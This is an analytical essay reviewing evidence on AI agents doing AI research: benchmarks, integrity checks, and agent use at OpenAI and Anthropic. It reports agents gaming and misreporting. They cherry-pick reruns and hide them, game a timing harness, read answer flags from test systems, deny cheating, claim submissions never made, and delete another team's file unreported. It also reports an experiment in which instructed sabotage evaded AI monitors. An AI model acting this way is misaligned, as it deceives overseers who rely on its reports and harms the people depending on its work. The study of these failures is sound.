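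Finally, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), project leaders Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for thinking imminent, runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely. This view could have affected which questions they chose and how they read the logs. They recruited coauthors who disagree with them, recorded predictions before the runs and released most of the material. The coauthors still disagree about what went wrong. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents could reason well enough but got stuck on their first conclusions. The right fix depends on the cause, because a fresh subagent might help an agent get past an early conclusion but wouldn't make it more creative.

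Kapoor and Narayanan also consider what would follow if the result holds up. If agents make half the work in a project a hundred times faster and leave the rest unchanged, the project takes $0.5+0.5/100=0.505$ of the original time, so it finishes only about twice as fast. But they concede that AI progress may not depend on open-ended projects like these. If methodical engineering matters as much as Clark thinks, the slow half may be much smaller.

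### Newer models on more problems

The shadow evaluations did not include the strongest models of late 2026. Kirgis and colleagues could not use Fable 5 because Anthropic had restricted its abilities in AI research, and GPT-6 Astra came out later. They planned further runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 on a larger set of papers.

A test from October covers some newer models, mostly in fields outside AI research. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists with ties to US national laboratories to propose follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Each scientist also listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. One proposed follow-up was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its results become useless. About half of the 15 follow-ups were exploratory like this,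 with no single number to improve. The agent received the proposed follow-up, all its conditions, and the original paper with its code and data. It had no time limit, and the researchers restarted it up to five times if it stopped with unfinished work.

Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. This rule is very strict, since a paper with a 95% chance of meeting each of 50 conditions would meet them all only 8% of the time. Some of the papers may therefore still have had value.

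The failures of honesty are more worrying. Of the papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done, described methods that did not match the code, or gave numbers that contradicted the logs. GPT-6 Astra passed this check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. No other agent passed it on any paper. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its lead could partly reflect a preference for its own work.

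Claude Opus 4.8 failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers, although Kirgis and colleagues had found no significant misrepresentation in the papers it wrote for them. This may be partly because Kirgis and colleagues looked for attempts to make a result more attractive, whereas Lee and colleagues failed a paper for any mismatch on their list. The agents in the shadow evaluations were also explicitly told to check their subagents' claims, and without that check, five false results could have ended up in the papers. Lee and colleagues also found problems in the logs that were similar to those in the shadow evaluations. Agents were too lenient in checking their own work, did not backtrack enough and quietly reduced the scope of the task.

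FrontierML, which the startup Synthetic Sciences released in November, is closer to AI research. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, the benchmark has 25 machine-learning challenges, such as training a language model without backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust each weight. The agent has 12 hours and access to Nvidia H100 processors. It has to devise its own experiments and measures of progress, and decide how far to trust them. A hidden evaluation then scores the model or method it submits.

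This makes FrontierML a compromise between a scored task and an open question. Someone else has decided what a good final result is, but the agent never sees its score, so it can't use the score to improve by trial and error. In the optimizer example, the agent would have to build its own fair comparison with AdamW. If it mistook a lucky seed for a real improvement, the hidden evaluation would probably reveal the error.

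None of the five models tested reached the benchmark's "high-performance" level on any challenge. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average, 0.523, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark uses its own normalized scale, so 0.523 doesn't mean Fable 5.2 did about half as well as a person. According to YesPress' *Synthetic Sciences* (2026), the company has two people and sells AI research agents, so it has a commercial interest in how the field measures them. It has released 15 of the challenges with complete records of the agents' work, so outsiders can check at least those.

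A related test by Epoch AI gave agents a single problem that people had recently solved, and their best effort achieved 15% of the human method's gain, as Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

### Scoring how an agent investigates

Expert grading takes days per paper, which is why Kirgis and colleagues covered only two questions. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs neither experts nor a correct answer. It scores the investigation itself, using the log of everything the agent wrote and ran.

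A language model first extracts the agent's claims and actions from the log. A claim might be a prediction that a higher learning rate will help, and an action might be a training run. Each item must quote the log word for word, and a program discards any whose quotation it can't find. The model then answers further questions that connect claims to the actions that tested them. A claim counts as supported or contradicted only if an experiment returned evidence about it, so an agent gets no credit for describing careful research that it never did.

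Most of the scores are simple fractions:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{opportunities taken}}{\text{opportunities offered}}$$

For example, every time an agent runs an experiment, it has a chance to look at the outcome and conclude something from it. In one run, the agent did this for 30 of 62 experiments, and 33 of its 59 checks changed the status of a claim it had made. Its score for experiments is the average of these two fractions, 0.52. Other scores measure whether the agent's beliefs rest on evidence and whether it repairs or explains ideas that turn out to be wrong. For reward hacking, an agent with $k$ violations scores $1/(1+k)$, so a single violation halves the score.

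Shi and colleagues applied this to 119 existing runs on 12 tasks in post-training, chip design and the nanoGPT speedrun. The logged results confirmed only 16% to 29% of the improvements that agents claimed. On 9 of 10 tasks, the best run tried more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did. If the number of late ideas were unrelated to success, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 1% of the time. This doesn't prove that late exploration causes success, since a better agent may have more ideas left. But it fits the shadow evaluations, where both OpenClaw agents settled on an approach early and then refined it for days.

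The scores depend on how much an agent writes down. Claude Opus 5 got 0.08 for experiments on the post-training tasks, compared with 0.51 for GPT-5.5, probably because Claude's logs leave out its reasoning. An agent that never states what an experiment is for can't get credit for an answer. Comparisons between models are therefore risky, although the scoring is fairly stable. Repeating the scoring changed a score by a median of 0.04, and using a different judge model changed it by 0.08.

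All 12 tasks also have a metric, so the method has not yet been tested on the kind of question it is meant for. The logs of the Personas run would be a good test. That agent tested its claims, reported what it found and withdrew its headline result when the evidence no longer supported it, so it might score well on evidence and revision. But its grader rejected the paper mainly for its choice of traits, data and measures, and counting tested claims may not reveal that such choices are poor.

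## Can agents tell whether their results are correct?

Agents can often tell when a result is wrong, but they don't always act on it. In the shadow evaluations, they withdrew several flattering results that failed closer checks. In other experiments, agents inflated their scores and noted this in their logs, but left it out of their reports. Anyone using an agent's results therefore needs checks that don't depend on the agent's own account.

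### What each kind of check can miss

The table lists five common checks, roughly in order of how much they settle.

| Check | What it establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Passing tests | The program behaves as expected in the tested cases | The tests miss the fault, or the agent cheated |
| A statistical bar over repeated runs | Chance alone is an unlikely explanation | The comparison is unfair, or the agent picked the best of many tries |
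| Replication by others | The result doesn't depend on one team's machine or luck | Both teams used the same flawed data, code or measure |
| Expert judgement | The question, comparison and conclusion make sense to someone who knows the field | Experts overlook errors or share a mistaken expectation |
| Machine-checked proof | A formal statement follows from its assumptions | The statement isn't what people wanted to know |

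The order is only rough, because the checks catch different errors. An expert can spot an unfair baseline, which repeated runs would not reveal, but can't tell from a paper that an agent trained its model eight times and reported only the best result.

An agent can pass a test by cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks that required finding a secret piece of text called a flag. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some agents searched the internet for published solutions or read the flag from the testing system's files.

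Agents also overlook honest mistakes that their tests don't cover. In assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting*, a small study of one company's code, researchers removed one check on the program's behavior from a finished refactor (a restructuring of code). They then gave agents the log of the session that had supposedly written the refactor. A hidden test failed until the agent restored the check. Agents restored it in all 36 sessions where the code had only moved to new files. On a rewrite of 2,782 lines, they restored it in only 8 of 74 sessions and often declared the work complete. The difference may be because old and new code are easy to compare line by line when they match, but the study did not isolate this factor.

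Replication is expensive for people, and agents could make it cheaper. Inherent's *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) introduces 310 tasks in which an agent must reproduce a figure from a research paper without seeing the original plot. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still had plenty of room to improve on these tasks, and a smaller model from Inherent did better than both.

An agent's failure to reproduce a result is harder to interpret when the agent also often fails to reproduce true results. If an agent reproduces 70% of true results and, through luck or shared errors, 10% of false ones, a success multiplies the odds that a result is true by seven. A failure only divides those odds by three, because the agent fails on 30% of true results and 90% of false ones.

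### How repeated runs can create a false gain

Repeated runs are a good protection against chance if the researcher averages them. If an agent reports only the best one, they make the problem worse. Suppose a new training method has no effect, and its score varies from run to run along a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. On average, the best of $n$ runs will lie above the method's true mean by

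$$c_n\,\sigma,\qquad c_n=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\; n\,\phi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz.$$

Here $\phi(z)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z$, and $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a run scores below $z$. For $z$ to be the best score, one of the $n$ runs has to score $z$ and the other $n-1$ have to score below it.

| Runs of a useless method | $c_n$ | Average false gain if $\sigma$ is 0.5 points | Chance that the best run is 2σ or more above the mean |
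|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.3 | 4.5% |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.7 | 17% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.9 | 37% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.3 | 90% |

An agent that averaged the same eight runs would have a standard error of only $0.5/\sqrt{8}$, or about 0.18 points. It could also choose the best run and retrain that version with new seeds, since the luck that made it best won't carry over.

Repeating tests until one passes can make most of an agent's positive results false. Suppose one in 20 of an agent's ideas works, and the agent tests each idea once, with a threshold of two standard deviations, which detects 80% of the ideas that work. About 65% of the ideas that pass then work. If the agent instead tests each idea up to eight times and accepts any pass, almost all the good ideas pass, but so do 17% of the useless ones, and only 24% of the ideas that pass work.

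The nanoGPT checker is strict enough that a recipe exactly at the target loss has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing. Even so, if an agent submitted 100 such recipes, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one passed.

### InnovationEval and its inflated results

Epoch AI's InnovationEval shows agents exploiting this effect. Its first results, which Owen and Bye reported in October 2026, came from a test of whether an agent can invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The agent had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyze the results and decide when to stop.

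The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a form of post-training introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026). When a model learns to program by trial and error, it usually gets a single score for each attempt, such as 1 if the code works and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO, a common method, gives every token in an attempt the same credit, equal to the attempt's score minus the average for a group of attempts at the same problem, so the credit doesn't show which part of the code was wrong. If every attempt in the group fails, all the credits are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

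SDPO also uses the feedback that comes with a failure, such as an error message. The model goes back over the attempt it has already written, this time with the feedback in its context window. Each token $y_t$ then gets its own credit:

$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The numerator is the probability the model gives to the token given the question $x$, the feedback $f$ and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. The denominator is the probability without the feedback. In an example from the paper, a model has to list the numbers up to $n$ and writes code that includes $n$. The feedback is to leave $n$ out. Suppose the faulty "+ 1" has a probability of 60% without the feedback and 15% with it. Its credit is $\ln(0.15/0.60)$, or about −1.39, so training makes the model less likely to write it again. The credit for the rest of the line stays close to zero.

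SDPO raised a small model's accuracy on a competitive programming test to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. It also reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts.

Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 the task because neither had seen the SDPO paper. Each agent had 3,000 hours of processor time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. Hübotter and colleagues' runs on science questions took about six hours on four processors, so 3,000 hours would be enough for about 125 runs of that size. If Epoch AI's runs were similar, the agents had enough computing time to measure the noise properly.

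Neither agent came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only the legitimate part of the improvement, the share fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the lucky ones. Both recognized in their logs that this would make the results look better than they were. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for some of the metrics. Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns. With noise of 0.5 points, picking the best of eight runs would produce a false gain about 9% as large as SDPO's 7.6-point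 gain in the programming test.

The write-ups also oversold the methods without stating anything plainly false. They described the mechanisms in detail but did not mention that the mechanisms had little effect, and they barely mentioned the existing work the agents had drawn on.

Epoch AI then tried newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It searched the starting code for the name "SDPO", but didn't say in its write-up that its method came from existing work. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. It then presented another change as its main new idea, although that change added little to the score. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so better ideas alone would not have been enough.

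The 15% doesn't mean that agents are 15% as good as human researchers. People also pursue training methods that fail, and those rarely become well-known papers, so SDPO is the best of many attempts. A researcher with the same budget and no knowledge of SDPO might not have matched it either. One method and two main agents are also too few for a general estimate. The evidence about honesty is stronger because it comes from the logs, which show that both agents did the same thing.

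### A real record with false gains on top

Inflated results can contain a real advance. In another test, three models tried to break the speed record for training a small network to recognize images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures. The record was 1.98 seconds to reach 94% accuracy on one Nvidia A100 processor. Each model got five runs of up to 100 million tokens, without internet access.

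Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the record. Claude Fable 5 got down to 1.83 seconds, a real gain of 7.6%. It began training on images shrunk from 32 pixels across to 24, moved up to 28 and finished at full size. An image 24 pixels across has 56% as many pixels as a full-size one, so the early steps take much less compute. This trick is common in contests with larger images, but no published CIFAR record had used it. Four of Fable 5's five runs found some version of it. Opus 4.8 also listed the idea but never tried it, because it wrongly believed that the existing solution already used it.

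The timing program the agents worked with showed a 22% gain for Fable 5, but Fable 5 had gamed the measurement. It had moved part of the work to a setup phase that the program didn't time, and added a 60-second pause before each run so that the processor could cool down and run faster. It also submitted identical code repeatedly until it landed on an unusually fast machine. After an audit removed the gaming, the researchers timed the cleaned-up solution 200 times and measured a gain of 7.6%.

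In one run, the agent made about 60 rounds of such submissions and then confirmed the result statistically. The contest was about faster training, but the training had not changed. The result would still pass a test for chance, because the fast machine really was faster. In its final report, the agent also took credit for parts of the network that were already in the starting code.

Fable 5 seems to have known which of its changes were genuine improvements and which only gamed the timing. In its notes, it called only changes to the training method or the low-level code "genuine". It often turned to the timing tricks after it had declared its work finished and the scaffold prompted it to keep improving. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also gamed the timing, but less often and less cleverly.

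Pressure to raise a score may explain why the same model can be honest on one task and misleading on another. GPT-5.6 Sol hid its reruns in InnovationEval but honestly reported a negative result in the shadow evaluations. Agents in the shadow evaluations had to answer a question and satisfy a referee, while those in InnovationEval and the CIFAR contest had to beat a score. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this, but researchers could easily test it by giving agents the same problem with and without a score to beat.

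### How often do agents cheat?

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, in which each model attempts every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of compiled code. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

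GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

Fable 5.2 is newer than the model that gamed the CIFAR contest, so Anthropic may have reduced the problem, but the two tests are too different to show this. Even a low rate makes cheating likely over a large project. If the chance of cheating is the same on every job, an agent with a rate of 0.8% has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 jobs, and an agent with a rate of 4.1% has a chance of over 98%. A group that runs hundreds of experiments would still have to look for the ones where the agent cheated.

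The cheating rate also depends on the task and on how closely auditors look. Kouremetis cites an earlier audit that found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. In Kouremetis's own study, where auditors examined all 1,518 runs, 37.1% of the passes under the normal prompt involved cheating. Stern warnings in the prompt cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after a warning, and agents shifted from searching the web to probing the testing system. Asking agents afterwards whether they cheated doesn't work well either. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it.

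People and AI judges can both miss cheating when they read logs. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses this by planting shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This method reliably counts uses of the planted shortcuts, but a research project can contain shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

Agents can also learn to cheat from each other, which is a risk for groups that keep a shared log of experiments. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's submissions. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was marked as rejected. A log of failed experiments is still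 useful, but these results suggest removing the details of a cheat rather than just labelling it.

### When the simulator is wrong

An honest agent can still report a wrong answer if its equipment misleads it. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tests this with a standard laboratory problem. The agent has to measure how well a plate of unknown material conducts heat, how much heat it stores and how fast it loses heat to the air. It receives data from one heating experiment, can design four more, and has a simulator to fit to the data. For each property, it must give a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value.

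In some of the tasks, the simulator leaves out real physics. The plate might have a glued joint that slows the heat, or its conductivity might rise with temperature while the simulator assumes it stays constant. The agent doesn't know this. The simulator can still fit the data closely, because a wrong value for one property partly makes up for the missing physics. In one task, the best fit looked nearly perfect but put the conductivity 12% too low.

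Nine models attempted 93 tasks three times each. If a model judges its own uncertainty correctly, the ranges it gives should contain the true value about 95% of the time.

| Model at its default setting | How often its ranges held the true value when physics was missing |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% |
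| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% |
| Three open-weight models | 20% to 38% |

The two best models did not succeed by giving wide ranges. In one task, the true conductivity at room temperature was 0.70. Astra heated the plate gently, so the conductivity hardly changed during the experiment, and reported 0.68 to 0.72. Opus 5.5 heated the plate hard every time and reported 0.80 to 1.75. Extrapolating its two fits linearly to zero heating would have given 0.71, but it didn't do this.

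The benchmark's scoring punishes confident errors heavily. On a logarithmic scale, an agent's score is the width of its range plus 40 times the distance by which the range misses the truth, and lower is better. Astra's range scores $\log_{10}(0.72/0.68)$, or 0.025. The range from Opus 5.5 scores

$$\log_{10}\frac{1.75}{0.80}+40\,\log_{10}\frac{0.80}{0.70}\approx 0.34+2.32=2.66.$$

Recognizing a problem did not always lead to a correct answer. Opus 5.5 named the missing physics in 35% of these runs, but its ranges in those runs contained the true value only 77% of the time. When Astra did not name the missing physics, its ranges still contained the true value 82% of the time, because it had chosen conditions in which the simulator was accurate. A reviewer who graded only the explanations would overrate Opus 5.5.

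Testing the agents' predictions would also have missed the errors. Each agent had to predict the result of a further experiment that it could not run. Every time physics was missing, the result fell within the ranges given by Astra and all the current Claude models. Opus 5.5's values for the properties were wrong but still good enough for prediction. Similarly, a training method can raise a score for reasons quite different from the ones an agent gives.

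Weston and colleagues then tried to help the weaker Claude models. Advising them to widen their ranges changed nothing. Telling them to look for conditions where the simulator is accurate brought their estimates closer to the true value, but they also narrowed their ranges, which still often missed it. More reasoning helped much more. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 5.5's ranges contained the true value 93% of the time, though it wrote about 76,000 tokens per run, compared with 3,300 for Astra at its default setting. Older and open-weight models barely improved with more reasoning.

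At that setting, Opus 5.5 also failed to submit an answer in 33 of 198 runs, after reaching a limit on how much text it could process. In 16 of those 33 runs, it stated that it had submitted one.

Clark, in *Import AI 482*, takes the results as a sign that the most powerful models are developing the scepticism that science requires. The evidence for this is good within the benchmark, because the true values are known exactly and the two leading models also did well on control tasks where nothing was wrong. But all the tasks concern the same laboratory problem, and the agent can easily repeat an experiment under gentler conditions, such as gentle heating. A team comparing optimizers has no equivalent check to show whether AdamW's settings are fair.

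### What a machine-checked proof settles

Mathematics has a much stronger check than any of these. If someone writes a proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs, a program can confirm that every step follows from the ones before. The outcome of the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether they wanted a certain answer. Picking the best of 1,000 attempts also does no harm, because an invalid step can't pass by luck.

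*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes an AI-generated proof that OpenAI released on November 24, 2026. The proof concerns how fast computers can multiply large matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two $n$-by-$n$ matrices the standard way takes about $n^3$ operations. Decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible value to be 2. According to OpenAI, the proof shows that it is exactly 9/4. For $n=10{,}000$, ignoring constant factors, that means $10^9$ operations instead of the standard method's $10^{12}$.

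In October, OpenAI published a method that achieves an exponent of 9/4, and outside researchers have since proved it again. The November paper adds a proof that no method can do better, with the exponent formalized in Lean. In this case, the machine-checked proof was more reliable than the experts' expectations.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it does. A proof about the exponent also doesn't show that the new method is faster on a real computer, because the exponent ignores constant factors, which can be enormous.

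Formal proof cannot settle most AI research questions. A team could prove in Lean that AdamW's formula multiplies a weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ when the gradient is zero, but not that a new optimizer trains language models faster than AdamW, because that depends on the data, the hardware and the settings used in the comparison.

### Is checking the bottleneck?

The contrast with mathematics supports the view that checking limits what agents can contribute to research. AI has solved a famous problem in mathematics, where the result was easy to check reliably, but agents have presented noise as progress in work that lacked such a check. Owen and Bye point out that people would have to check all of an agent's research carefully, which makes the agent less useful. If an agent finishes a project every day and an expert needs two days to check each one, the team gets one trustworthy result every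 two days, and adding more agents doesn't increase that rate.

But mathematics differs from AI research in other ways. A proof doesn't require a computing cluster or a week-long experiment. Developers can also use the same automatic checks to train models on mathematics, and this training may have made the models better at finding proofs as well as confirming them.

Several results suggest that agents are limited by more than their ability to check their work. The agents in InnovationEval knew that their reruns were misleading, so being better at spotting false gains would not have given them a better method. Those that knew about SDPO still could not match it. In the nanoGPT speedrun, agents had a checker they could not fool and found no fundamentally new method. A reliable check would stop false claims and give agents a clear signal, but they would still need ideas and the skill to carry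 them out.

Agents might relieve the bottleneck by checking each other's work, but that is hard to rely on so far, partly because AI judges often disagree about where a failed run went wrong. Clark also describes an experiment in which Scale AI told agents to secretly sabotage a model they were helping to train, for example by biasing a filter for training data. The agents built in the sabotage in 36% of 374 runs, and the AI monitors often found those runs no more suspicious than honest ones. This shows that reading logs is a weaker check on an agent that is trying to hide something than on one like Fable 5, which wrote down that it was fishing. The experiment doesn't show that agents would sabotage a model by themselves, because these agents were following instructions.

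Even a perfect way to check results would leave part of research undone. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They think companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks.

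The same distinction matters in AI research. A team could confirm over many runs that a new optimizer beats AdamW on a small model and still not know why. Without an explanation, the team has little basis for predicting whether the advantage will hold in a model 100 times larger, and may have to pay for the large training run to find out.

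## How much research work do agents do inside research organisations?

Inside AI companies, agents rarely carry out a research project from start to finish. Researchers hand them parts of a project, correct them along the way and decide what to do with the results. Figures from OpenAI and Anthropic show that agents do a large and growing share of the coding and experiment running, while people still choose the research questions.

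It is less clear how much this speeds up research. The best outside estimate is that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, a much smaller change than the growth in code or agent use.

### OpenAI's usage figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's research organization used coding agents up to mid-August. It counts everyone there as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

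| Measure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent running time | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Hours that all agents ran, in units of eight hours |
| Use by the median researcher | over $600 a day | The cost of the agents' work at the prices OpenAI charges customers |
| Use at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 a day | The same cost for a much heavier user |
| Experiments | highest since tracking began in January 2025 | Experiments per person actively running them |
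| Human intervention | more than half of successful tasks | Tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours, and in which someone stepped in at least once |

The 3.1 agent-workdays come to 24.8 hours of agent time for every eight hours of human work, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. A researcher who keeps four agents running for a little over six hours each would reach that total. The figure measures running time, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes it as more than three days of "research output" per human day. An afternoon that an agent spends on a hopeless idea counts the same as an afternoon spent finding a serious bug.

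The dollar figures have the same weakness because they include the cost of failed work. They do show how unevenly people use agents, since the figure at the 90th percentile is more than ten times the median researcher's. The number of experiments is a closer measure of research, but OpenAI notes that its computing capacity also grew significantly, so agents don't account for the whole increase. Rerunning an experiment with different random seeds until one gives a good result would also raise the count.

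The company also sorted the agents' output by Epoch AI's categories of research work. In January, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were producing more in every category, with notable growth in technical help and monitoring runs. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of the output. That fraction probably understates the importance of planning, because deciding which experiment to run takes far fewer words than writing the code for it.

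Agents succeeded more often as the year went on. OpenAI had another agent judge the outcomes and left out sessions where the result was uncertain, so the success rates apply to work that is fairly easy to check. The intervention figure combines short hints with corrections that rescued the task. Either way, most successes on tasks of half a day or more were joint work by people and agents.

OpenAI says it has met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. By its definition, such a system works under human direction and can finish "well-defined research tasks", some of which would occupy a skilled person for several days. An agent could meet this definition and still fail as agents did in the shadow evaluations, where nobody had defined the experiments for them.

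OpenAI's next target is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It describes this only loosely, as a system that advances deep learning and alignment under human supervision. Kahn takes it to mean a system that can set its own research questions. Whether OpenAI meets the target could depend on which definition is used.

### How GPT-5.6 Sol trained Luna

OpenAI's best-known example of delegated research work is the post-training of Luna, a smaller model, by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a "fairly under-specified prompt" in Codex, asking it to find the right training configuration, choose suitable processors, start the training script and check that everything was running correctly. Kathy Shi, a researcher at OpenAI, said a team of senior researchers might previously have done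 this work.

Another employee, Jason Liu, later explained that most of the training configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training. Sol had to adapt it to a smaller model and run the job, but did not devise the recipe. In the optimizer example, this would be like taking AdamW settings that work on a large model and adjusting them for a small one, which takes skill but does not require a new method.

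Liu estimated that the job would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks. If they had worked on it full time, Sol saved four person-weeks, which is a lot for a single prompt. But OpenAI chose to publicize this case, and METR (2026) warns that such reporting is biased towards successes.

OpenAI redacted part of the prompt, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance it contained. The Decoder also doesn't report how many attempts Sol needed, how often people stepped in, or how Luna compares with a version trained by people. That comparison matters most, because poor settings would produce a weaker model without any error message.

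Sol also scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's internal index of self-improvement, which covers tasks such as debugging research systems and improving another model. The higher score is evidence of progress between models, but it doesn't show how much of a real project Sol could do.

### Anthropic's account of its own research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, distinguishes between carrying out work and choosing what to work on. As of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

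The share of an agent's code that is worth keeping also matters. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' SWE-bench Verified fixes that passed the tests. Those projects were open-source, but at Anthropic, many staff think Claude's code is now about as good as their own.

Claude does best at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic tests each new model by having it make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic cautions that these speedups depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so nobody should expect a real training run to become 52 times faster.

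The company's main example of a whole project is the study in which Claude agents trained a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. The score was the share of a gap that each method closed:

$$\frac{\text{result}-\text{weak teacher's result}}{\text{strong model's result with correct answers}-\text{weak teacher's result}}$$

Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and how to score it. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

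Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement about what to do next. Its staff found 129 moments in real research sessions where a person had taken an unhelpful direction. They showed models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared the model's suggestion with what the person had done. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%.

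The improvement is evidence that models are getting better at such choices, but the 64% doesn't mean Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. At 127 other moments, where the person had chosen well, models won only about 20% of the time. If good and bad moves were equally common, the two rates would average about 42%.

People at Anthropic still choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. In a hypothetical, and without supporting measurements, Anthropic described setting direction as a single-digit percentage of all work. The Decoder misreports this as Anthropic saying that people make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions.

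### Do researchers get more done?

Surveying researchers is the easiest way to measure how much of their work agents do, but their answers are unreliable. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

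*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, raises questions about exactly what the poll asked and how long people spent answering. METR (2026) had similar objections to a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, including its sample size and how it framed its questions.

A randomized trial avoids these problems, but trials have become harder to run. METR's trial in early 2025 found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why a follow-up with newer tools did not produce a reliable result. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If those developers benefit most from AI, the trial would underestimate the speed-up. Some of the developers who did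 take part ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long they spent on each task.

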